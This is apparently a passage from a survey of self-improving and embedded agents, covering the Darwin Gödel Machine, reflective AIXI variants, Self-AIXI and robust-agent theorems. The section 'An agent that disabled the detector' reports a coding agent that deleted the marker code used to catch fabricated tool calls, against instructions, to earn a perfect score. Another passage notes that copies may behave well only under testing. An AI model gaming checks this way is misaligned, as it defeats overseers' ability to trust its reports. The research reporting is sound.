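Without a proof, an agent can estimate the value of the policy it would install, using the realistic value function, and accept the change if the estimate is high enough. It then needs to predict what the new policy would do, but not to prove anything about it. As Tětek and colleagues showed, the loss from slightly bad choices can grow with repeated changes, while the loss from a slightly wrong utility function, model of the environment or discount factor doesn't. The figures below compare these four imperfections for a discount factor of 0.9:

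| Imperfection | Size of the error | Bound on the value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing badly | Each choice is within 0.01 of the best | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | At most 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong model of the environment | At most 0.01 in the probability of any set of next percepts | About 1.65 at any step |
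| Wrong discount factor | Depends on how far it is from the right one | Doesn't grow, but can be large |

The loss from bad choices grows more slowly if the agent discounts less. The bound on this loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and about every 229 steps with a factor of 0.99.

A loss can be large even if it doesn't grow. Suppose the agent's designers would use a discount factor of 0.99, but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose either a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. The agent values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. Under the designers' discount factor, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second is worth 93.2.

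Bad choices can also leave the agent with a policy that fails only in unusual circumstances. In a case adapted from one of Tětek and colleagues' examples, an agent considers a policy that works perfectly unless the next percept is one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. After that percept, the policy earns nothing forever, a loss of 9. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with a margin of error of 0.01 could install the policy.

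Tětek and colleagues point out that, in their model, knowing how error-prone it is wouldn't necessarily help an agent be more careful about changing itself, because its reasoning about its own errors can be wrong by the same margin as the rest of its reasoning. They leave open whether an agent that could judge its own limits more accurately than it judged everything else would be more reluctant to self-modify.

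### Testing modified copies

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system modifies coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed. The agent changes the code around it, such as its tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things. Each round has these steps:

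1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
5. If its code runs and it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

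On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, the new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best later one solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score went from 14.2% to 30.7%. One successful change was to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Another was to make several attempts at a task and ask a language model to choose the best.

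Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon levelled off, so the later agents seem to have become better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

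The tests are noisy, however. An agent that can solve 40% of such tasks will often score 6 points too high or too low on a sample of 60, which is enough to hide many small improvements and some damage. The search also favours agents that happen to suit the sample. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Still, much of the gain carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%.

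### An agent that disabled the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to tackle a different fault. With a long input, the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result, such as a report that a set of tests had been run and had all passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool call was made up. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding this fault and using real tools.

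After 150 rounds on just three tasks, one agent had scored 1.67 by finding and removing some of the fake results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could read it. But the agents could edit the code that produced the markers, so part of the measuring system was in the agents themselves. A system that selected agents only by score would have kept the cheating agent and ranked it above the more honest one. The researchers caught the cheat because they could read what each modification had changed.

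### The successors

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. This protects the system in the same way that the backup protected AIXItl in Botworld, because an agent that ruins its own code can't damage the versions it came from. Later systems have changed both how they choose agents and how much agents can rewrite.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the machine's measure, "clade-level metaproductivity", as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Schmidhuber's target theorem likewise takes into account everything that would follow from a rewrite, including later rewrites, while an agent's own test score measures only how good it is now.

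Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as the earlier Gödel Agent did. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has brought improvements across several domains. But a bad change to that procedure could impair an agent's ability to make or judge the next change. Gödel Agent alters its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, from 2025, builds new tools for itself during a task. These changes take effect immediately, so the agent can't finish testing them before adopting them unless it also keeps a working copy.

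### What a trial on a copy can miss

Testing a change on a copy can reveal damage that nobody predicted. If the machine that proved it should delete its memory checks had first tested the deletion on a copy, the copy would soon have broken down on the same hardware, and the tester wouldn't have needed a correct theory of the memory to see it. An agent can't learn from its own death, but when a copy fails, the original is still intact and something is left to observe the failure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure runs the tests and observes the failures, so the agents don't even have to believe that they resemble the copy.

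The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare faults. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flip at each step, the copy would survive a 60-step trial about 94% of the time, but a 5,000-step trial less than 1% of the time. A rare fault in the code is just as easy to miss. If a change makes an agent fail on one task in 100, the fault will not appear in about 55% of 60-task trials or about 13% of 200-task trials.

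The copy must also face the same dangers as the original. Testing a copy in a cool laboratory won't show what heat does to a robot near a volcano. Whoever designs the trial needs a fairly accurate idea of what the hardware depends on to know which conditions to reproduce, so the trial shifts some of the self-modelling to them.

A coding benchmark wouldn't detect a change that gave an agent a different goal but left it just as good at coding, because the benchmark doesn't measure goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make such faults worse with each generation. A copy may also behave well only during the test. The evolution strategy's policy, for example, behaved well in simulation but exploited a flaw when it ran in reality.

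Finally, testing the finished copy of a change doesn't show whether the agent can install it safely. The power could fail while a robot is overwriting its only program. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this danger by writing each new agent separately and keeping the old one, but a robot with a single computer may not have room for both.

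## Formal agents that include themselves in what they predict

A robot with one computer and no room for a test copy has to predict the effects of changing its own program. If it reasons as AIXI does, it needs hypotheses in which the world contains that program. But neither AIXI nor AIXItl is in its own hypothesis class.

### Too hard to compute, or too big to fit

No program can compute AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter note that its exact choices may not even be limit-computable. A function is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its guess and get ever closer to the right value, even though nobody can tell from the guesses how close it has come. AIXI's exact choices may require a limit of limits, in which each guess is itself the limit of an endless process.

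AIXItl is computable, but it is too big to fit inside any hypothesis it considers. Suppose it considers programs of up to 20 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per cycle. There are about two million such programs, so AIXItl needs about two billion steps per cycle. A world that contains it must carry out all those steps, but no hypothesis may use more than 1,000. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) concludes that a predictor with limits like these assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit doesn't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises in proportion.

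These obstacles rule out a complete simulation, but not a rough self-model like Cai's. A short program could predict that the machine in the corner gets hot when it works, without reproducing the machine's calculations. But to judge a new planner, an agent has to predict what the planner would choose, which it can't do from a rule about heat.

### What a solution would have to specify

Solomonoff's prediction problem is precise because it specifies which environments count (every program that prints bits), how to score a predictor in each, and how much weight each environment gets (shorter programs get more). For each bit, a predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared, so giving 80% to the right bit scores about −0.22 and giving it 50% scores about −0.69.

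Soares asks for equally precise choices for a predictor inside the world, and finds all three difficult:

- Most programs don't contain the predictor, so it makes little sense to test it against them. But nobody has an accepted definition of when a program contains a given agent. The real world must also be among the candidates, even if today's physics is wrong.
- An agent inside the world can improve its predictions by building a new sensor or by making its surroundings duller. A scoring rule has to settle whether either counts as success.
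- The weights should favour simple worlds, but it isn't clear how to measure simplicity until someone has said what a possible world is.

AIXI compares two actions by feeding each to the same program. But a deterministic machine in a deterministic world does only one thing, so a theory has to explain what it means to ask what would happen if the machine did something else. An agent also has to find the objects of its goal in whatever model it learns. Soares gives the example of an agent that should make diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The agent's best model of physics may not contain anything that exactly matches an atom.

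Soares expects the answers to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable. He wants them as a standard for judging real programs, as Solomonoff induction is for prediction. The agents described below mostly address his question about which worlds to include, and some also change how the agent evaluates its actions.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that programs can consult about other programs, including ones that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability above $p$. The oracle $O$ must obey

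$$
O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(T(x)=1)>p,\\ 0 & \text{if } P(T(x)=0)>1-p,\end{cases}
$$

and it may answer at random when neither condition holds.

The random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is also wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

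Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor constructed reflective AIXI in the same year. It considers every world that a program with access to such an oracle could generate. It queries the oracle to find the action with the highest expected reward, and picks at random between equally good actions. Reflective AIXI is therefore itself a program with oracle access, so the worlds it considers include some that contain machines running reflective AIXI.

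Game theorists had been looking for something similar since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked how players can learn to predict each other if each player's strategy depends on beliefs about the others. Their condition for success is that every player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that each player gives the others' actual strategies a probability above zero. This condition is easy to meet for a tiny set of strategies but hard for a large one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set.

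They also prove that certain players who use Thompson sampling will converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The players don't need to know the rules of the game beforehand. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

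Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it ran. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any result shown for AIXI, and call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

It solves the problem of computability but doesn't automatically remove the Cartesian boundary. Wyeth and colleagues construct a player's environment from the game and all the other players, leaving out the player itself. The player can have a perfect model of an identical machine across the room and still treat its own actions as inputs from outside that environment. An anvil falling on the other machine would change what that machine does. To expect the same of itself, the player would need beliefs about its own later actions that depend on what happens to its hardware.

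### Learning to predict one's own choices

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that has beliefs about its own later actions. It was designed to save planning effort. AIXI searches through every possible future at each step and then discards the results. Game-playing systems such as MuZero instead train a network to predict the good moves that their search finds, so they can reuse what they have learned. Self-AIXI is an idealised version of this method.

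The agent keeps a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following:

$$
\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).
$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the agent's probability for policy $\pi$ after history $h$, which it updates on its own actions. If one policy chooses R 90% of the time and another chooses it 50% of the time, each R the agent sees itself choose multiplies the odds of the first policy over the second by 1.8, and ten in a row multiply them by about 357. The value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI's formula takes a maximum only at the present step, whereas AIXI's also takes one at every later step.

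This is close to the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in the whisky experiment. Self-AIXI can consider a policy that behaves well until the agent drinks, then moves at random. If its own history supports that policy, it will expect a poor result from drinking. It can also consider a policy that changes after a new planner is installed, so it can represent both damage and deliberate modification. Whether it gives these changes enough probability before they happen depends on its prior.

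Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

The theorem depends heavily on two conditions. First, the policies Self-AIXI considers must include its own. Catt and colleagues left the choice of such a policy class to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The second condition, "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse off the agent can be after actions it wouldn't normally take. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

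He illustrates the problem with an agent on an island that would rather be on the next one. It can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. An agent that trusts itself to swim jumps in. A self-predicting agent that assigns only a 40% probability to swimming values the jump at 0.4, so it stays. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

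The same caution would save its life if cold water did disrupt its decisions. In that case, AIXI would jump and drown, because its formula assumes that it will choose well in the water. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. Designers can make an agent trust its later choices by having it plan them all in advance, but then it can't allow for anything interfering with them.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

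Self-AIXI's prior treats its policy and its environment as two independent programs, so its choices tell it nothing directly about the environment. Joint AIXI, the version that Wyeth and Hutter analyse in most detail, drops this separation. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, as though a single process had generated all of it. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ predicts what the agent will do as well as what it will perceive. After history $h$ and action $a$, the agent's probability for the next percept $e$ is

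$$
\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.
$$

The weight $w_i(ha)$ is larger for hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well, including the one it is now considering.

An agent like this can treat its own behaviour as a symptom. Suppose it gives equal probability to sound wiring and faulty wiring, and expects to reach for the left-hand cup 10% of the time if the wiring is sound and 40% of the time if it is faulty. When it reaches left, its belief in a fault rises to

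$$
\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.1}=80\%.
$$

AIXI would learn nothing from the choice itself, only from what followed.

As an odd side effect, Joint AIXI may avoid reaching left because doing so would be evidence of a fault, even though reaching left doesn't cause one. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and contrast it with causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects.

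Joint AIXI predicts its own actions when it learns, but doesn't use those predictions when it plans. Wyeth and Hutter define its policy as the best one for the distribution above, so its formula maximizes over actions at every later step, as AIXI's does. It might therefore become convinced that its wiring is faulty and still plan as if it will choose correctly from now on.

### An environment that copies the last action

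Joint AIXI can also have trouble learning something very simple. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the agent observes nothing and receives a reward equal to its last action, either 0 or 1. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the agent assigns to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, however long it runs. If that level were 0.9, then after 100 such lapses the agent would have assigned the rewards so far a combined probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

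AIXI can't fail in this way. It gives the copying environment some starting weight $w$, and that environment predicts every reward with certainty whatever the actions are. The combined probability AIXI assigns to the correct rewards therefore never falls below $w$, so it can seriously mispredict rewards only a limited number of times.

Joint AIXI lacks this protection because its hypotheses must also predict the actions. A hypothesis that copies perfectly but treats the actions as coin flips loses half its weight at every step relative to one that predicts the actions correctly. An adversary who knows the agent's beliefs can choose actions to exploit this.

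Normalizing the agent's semimeasure removes the failure. This means dividing its probabilities for the next symbol by their total, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized version eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts never stop. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

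Together, the two theorems imply that the agent gives the lost probability to neither reward. The normalized agent becomes certain of the copy even on the adversary's sequence, so the probability of the opposite reward must become negligible compared with that of the correct one. At a bad moment, the agent might give 0.9 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the opposite one and nothing to any other percept, which leaves 0.099 missing. Normalizing raises 0.9 to $0.9/0.901$, or about 0.999.

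Martin and colleagues interpreted missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On that reading, joint AIXI models the copying rule correctly but keeps assigning probability to its percepts being about to end. Normalizing fixes this by removing the possibility of an end, which would be a poor tradeoff for an agent that also had to learn that an anvil could destroy it. Its designers would need to represent death in some other way, such as with an explicit death percept.

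### Why the failure may never happen

The theorem requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to defeat the agent, but a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions. In the copying environment, sending 1 is always best, and an agent that settled on it would produce the history 1111…, which a very short program can print. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees good predictions for such a history.

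Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on sending 1. Its actions come from a maximization that may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that generates them may not be in its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about the actions, so they treat them as adversarial. They don't know whether the agent's own policy ever produces a harmful sequence, or whether the agent learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The theorem rules out one way of proving that joint AIXI would succeed, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI fails.

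Wyeth and Hutter also mention a variant that avoids this failure. It first turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, then weights these environments only by how well they predict percepts. A hypothesis loses no weight for mispredicting actions, so the variant gives every percept sequence at least as much probability as AIXI does, up to a constant factor. But this also means that reaching for the left-hand cup would not in itself make the agent suspect its wiring.

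### Planning one step ahead

Wyeth combines the pieces in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. It uses a reflective oracle, so its own policy is in its hypothesis class. And like Self-AIXI, it chooses only its next action and predicts the rest:

$$
\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ ha\Big].
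$$

His main example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose a visit to one of these rooms is worth 10 if the robot behaves properly and −20 if it doesn't, and that it behaves properly half the time. AIXI would keep going back, because it plans to behave properly on every visit and so expects 10. An agent that predicts its own behaviour expects

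$$
0.5\times10+0.5\times(-20)=-5,
$$

and stays out. Wyeth prefers this to the heating games that Soares described. He argues that an agent that controls its own computations would learn which of them heat its computer, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If the heat makes it take actions it didn't intend, planning alone won't reveal the danger.

Wyeth shows that under strong assumptions, the agent's estimates converge to the correct values, accounting for the corruption. The environment, the policy and the corruption must all be computable with the oracle, and the corruption must leave every action with at least a small chance of occurring. He calls examples that meet these conditions contrived. The agent also makes a mistake that the off-policy version of AIXI doesn't: if a fault always swaps two actions, the agent keeps selecting the one it wants carried out, and its body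 keeps doing the other.

With a reflective oracle, it matters less whether an agent uses one joint distribution over its policy and environment or two separate ones. Wyeth shows that each kind of prior then gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent that starts by treating its policy and environment as independent can therefore learn that they are connected, and one that starts with a joint distribution can learn that they are independent.

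Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will go on following its own policy, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the result is true as stated. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself, but an agent can still give its own good behaviour a high probability.

In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will follow its policy, which is to stay. To value a jump, it has to imagine that it has jumped, which is impossible if it follows its policy. Its estimate therefore depends entirely on the other 1% of its beliefs, under which it may sink.

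A related puzzle arises if the agent reads its own source code. It would become almost certain of what it will do, so its estimates for every other action would depend on hypotheses it considers extremely improbable. This is a version of Soares's question about what it means for a machine to do something that it won't do. The calculation never divides by zero, because the agent gives every finite history some probability, but nobody has worked out how the agent would behave.

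### Learning about oneself from similar agents

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google similarly combined joint prediction with reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider "universes", each of which describes the agent, its surroundings and how the agent changes as it learns. The agents choose either by planning ahead or by learning to predict their own good choices. If the true universe is among those an agent considers, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even when other learning agents keep changing the world around it.

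Most of their results concern several agents that predict each other. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that believes its copy will make the same choice with probability $s$ expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s+4(1-s)=4-3s$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ exceeds two thirds. A causal reasoner defects, because its choice can't affect the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for agents that account for such similarities, and prove that their agents converge to one of these kinds.

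Their prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent might take 1,020, because the description can reuse the first program. If both universes fit what the agent has seen, the one with the copies is overwhelmingly more probable under the prior.

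This is relevant to the machines that watch an anvil destroy one of their group, because it gives some reason to expect that a program treating the observers' hardware like any other machine's would be short. The reason isn't conclusive, because a hypothesis must still specify which machine's percepts the agent receives, and a hypothesis that predicts percepts after that machine is destroyed may need few extra bits. Similarity between agents is also a less reliable guide if they share a program but run on different hardware.

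Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in November 2021, departs further from AIXI. It is a theory of naturalized induction, which means learning by an agent that is part of the world it learns about. The agent's hypotheses are about which computations the physical world runs, and the agent looks for its own program among them. Wyeth describes the wider research programme, infra-Bayesianism, as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties without assigning probabilities to the unknown results of computations. He finds it promising for agents with limited computing power, but suspects it will be hard to show that any such algorithm is a good model of a superintelligence, because a superintelligence could have invented a better one.

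### When computing power is limited

An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to want a faster processor, use a calculator or write down intermediate results. Wyeth once hoped to extend AIXI's theory to these matters but has concluded that the theory can't address them directly. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own repeated improvement. The limitation applies to every agent above that relies on a reflective oracle.

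Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes self-modeling agents partly to address this problem. Such an agent has limited resources and learns a model of its own calculations of future value, which it can use to evaluate an increase in its resources. Suppose Cai has less memory on some days than on others and turns fewer tiles grey on those days. Cai could learn from this record that memory is valuable without a theory of how its planner uses memory. The record would be less useful for evaluating an upgrade far beyond anything Cai has experienced. Hibbard also intends the framework to make agents harder for others to predict and to keep their goals consistent with their designers' definitions. He doubts that it is easy to prove an agent will behave ethically, and suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

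Orseau and Ring go furthest towards putting the agent inside the world. In their space-time embedded model, the agent is a string of bits that the environment stores, changes and runs. The environment decides how much computation the agent gets. The designers choose only its first program, $\pi_1$, which may be at most $\tilde l$ bits long:

$$
\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].
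$$

Here $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$, $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $u$ is the utility. The maximum is taken only over the first choice, and the later steps contain only predictions of what the world will do to the program. Damage, upgrades and a slower processor all enter the calculation in the same way.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, the grid world mentioned earlier. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. If a motionless agent has a 1% chance of being hit at each step, its heart lasts about 100 steps on average. A program that dodged nine in ten gliders would last about 1,000 steps, so it would score higher under the formula.

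The best program does not have to contain a self-model or even represent the utility function. The designers' formula requires knowledge of how the world treats the program, but the program itself may survive through reflexes. If a self-model would help it survive and fits within $\tilde l$ bits, the best program may include one. Orseau and Ring deliberately do not prescribe how an agent should reason about itself.

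But the formula gives designers little guidance. As Soares points out, they have to supply $\rho$, which means already having good beliefs about the world. They then have to search through an astronomical number of programs. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring also show that no agent can be best in every environment once its code is part of the world, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards every program except that one.

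The agents differ in what they can take into account:

| Agent | Damage to itself | Deliberate change to itself | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Can model damage to an identical machine, but treats its own actions as inputs | Can model a changed machine in the same way | Has no use for it |
| Self-AIXI | Can learn that its later actions will go wrong | Can predict different later actions | Has no use for it |
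| Joint AIXI | Can treat odd actions as evidence of a fault, but plans as if it will choose well | Plans as if its later choices will still be the best | Has no use for it |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Learns the effects of corruption under strong assumptions | Can predict its changed choices, without a guarantee that it chooses well | Has no use for it |
| Agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Their universes can describe it | Their universes can describe it | Unlimited in the idealised version |
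| Hibbard's self-modeling agents | Could learn from past drops in value | Could learn from similar past changes | Can evaluate it |
| Orseau and Ring's embedded agents | The designers' formula includes it | The designers' formula includes it | The designers' formula includes it |

A theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power may also describe agents that could not exist. Wyeth points out that a universe with limited computing power can contain only agents with limited computing power. Theorists could study what happens as these limits rise, but he warns that the result may depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than its environment's.

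## Whether success in many environments requires a self-model

Orseau and Ring's best program might survive on reflexes alone, without any beliefs about itself. If such a program could also do well in many different environments, Bensinger would be wrong that robust agents need accurate beliefs about their hardware. Theorists have approached the question by assuming only that an agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, then working out what it must have learned. Roboticists have investigated it more directly by breaking robots and studying how they can recover.

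### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an early result of this kind in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator could be a heating controller, the system's state could be the weather, and the outcome $Z$ could be the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby's regulator tries to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy:

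$$H(Z)=-\sum_z P(z)\log P(z).$$

The entropy is zero if the room is always at the same temperature, and highest if every temperature is equally likely.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem as showing that, among the simplest regulators that minimize this entropy, the action is a deterministic function of the system's state. Suppose that on cold mornings the controller sometimes picks a high setting, which gives 21 degrees, and sometimes a low one, which gives 17. Settling on one of them would make the temperature more predictable, so the best controller never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures. It might still choose at random between two settings that lead to the same temperature, but a simpler controller would always pick the same one.

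Conant and Ashby treated this function from states to actions as a model of the system. But the function can be constant. If the low setting keeps the room at 20 degrees in any weather, a controller stuck on low is a perfect regulator and therefore, under the theorem, a model of the weather. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

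*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different theorem that also covers agents that regulate themselves. An observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, such as those where an animal's body temperature is between 36 and 38 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the system never leaves after starting there. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates as its sensors receive input.

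This is weaker support for a self-model than it might seem. Even if the agent regulates only its own body, the beliefs are about its environment. They may also be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent. Virgo and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it explains how simple machines can do their jobs with no apparent internal model.

### What a robust decision-maker must have learned

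Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach a stronger conclusion by asking more of the agent. It has to keep making good decisions after changes to its surroundings, which they call distributional shifts. A shift $\sigma$ might fix a variable at some value or add noise to it. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't retrain, and its policy $\pi_\sigma$ must come within $\delta$ of the best possible expected utility:

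$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta.$$

The shortfall is the agent's regret. Suppose the bound holds for every shift that changes variables without regard to the values of the others, and for every random mixture of such shifts. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, someone who knows the utility function and sees the agent's policies can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact if $\delta=0$, and for small $\delta$ its error grows in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, they prove that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose policies with low regret.

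An invented example shows how an observer could recover the model. An agent must decide whether to order a spare processor for a machine with a cooling fan. Ordering gains 6 if the processor has overheated and loses 4 if it hasn't. The observer knows these payoffs and wants to find $p$, the probability that the processor overheats when the fan is off.

Engineers switch off the fan. With probability $q$ they do nothing else, and otherwise they also cool the processor by other means so that it can't overheat. The agent knows $q$, but not which of the two happened. Ordering is then worth, on average,

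$$q\,[6p-4(1-p)]-4(1-q)=10pq-4,$$

so an optimal agent starts ordering when $q$ passes $0.4/p$. If the observer varies $q$ and sees the agent switch at 57%, then $p$ must be about 70%. A similar test with the fan running might give 5%. The observer could then conclude that the fan's failure makes the processor overheat, and that the two faults don't merely tend to occur together.

An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.2 may switch anywhere between 54% and 60%, so the observer's estimate of $p$ could be anything from 67% to 74%. Richens and Everitt tested their method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the errors depend on the permitted regret.

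The theorem shows that the agent's policies, taken together, carry the same information as a causal diagram, though the agent doesn't have to contain anything that looks like one.

### Can the agent's own body be one of the variables?

The overheating processor could belong to the agent itself. The theorem applies to a variable describing any hardware, as long as the variable affects the agent's utility and the agent's decision doesn't affect the variable. The second condition excludes an agent that could cool its processor by doing less work. Richens and Everitt expect their theorem to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, shows the result holds "even under mediation", where the decision influences the environment.

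The theorem covers some damage to the agent's sensors. Richens and Everitt count the loss of an input to the policy as a shift, so the agent may have to choose well after its camera fails. But they exclude shifts that change the decision itself.

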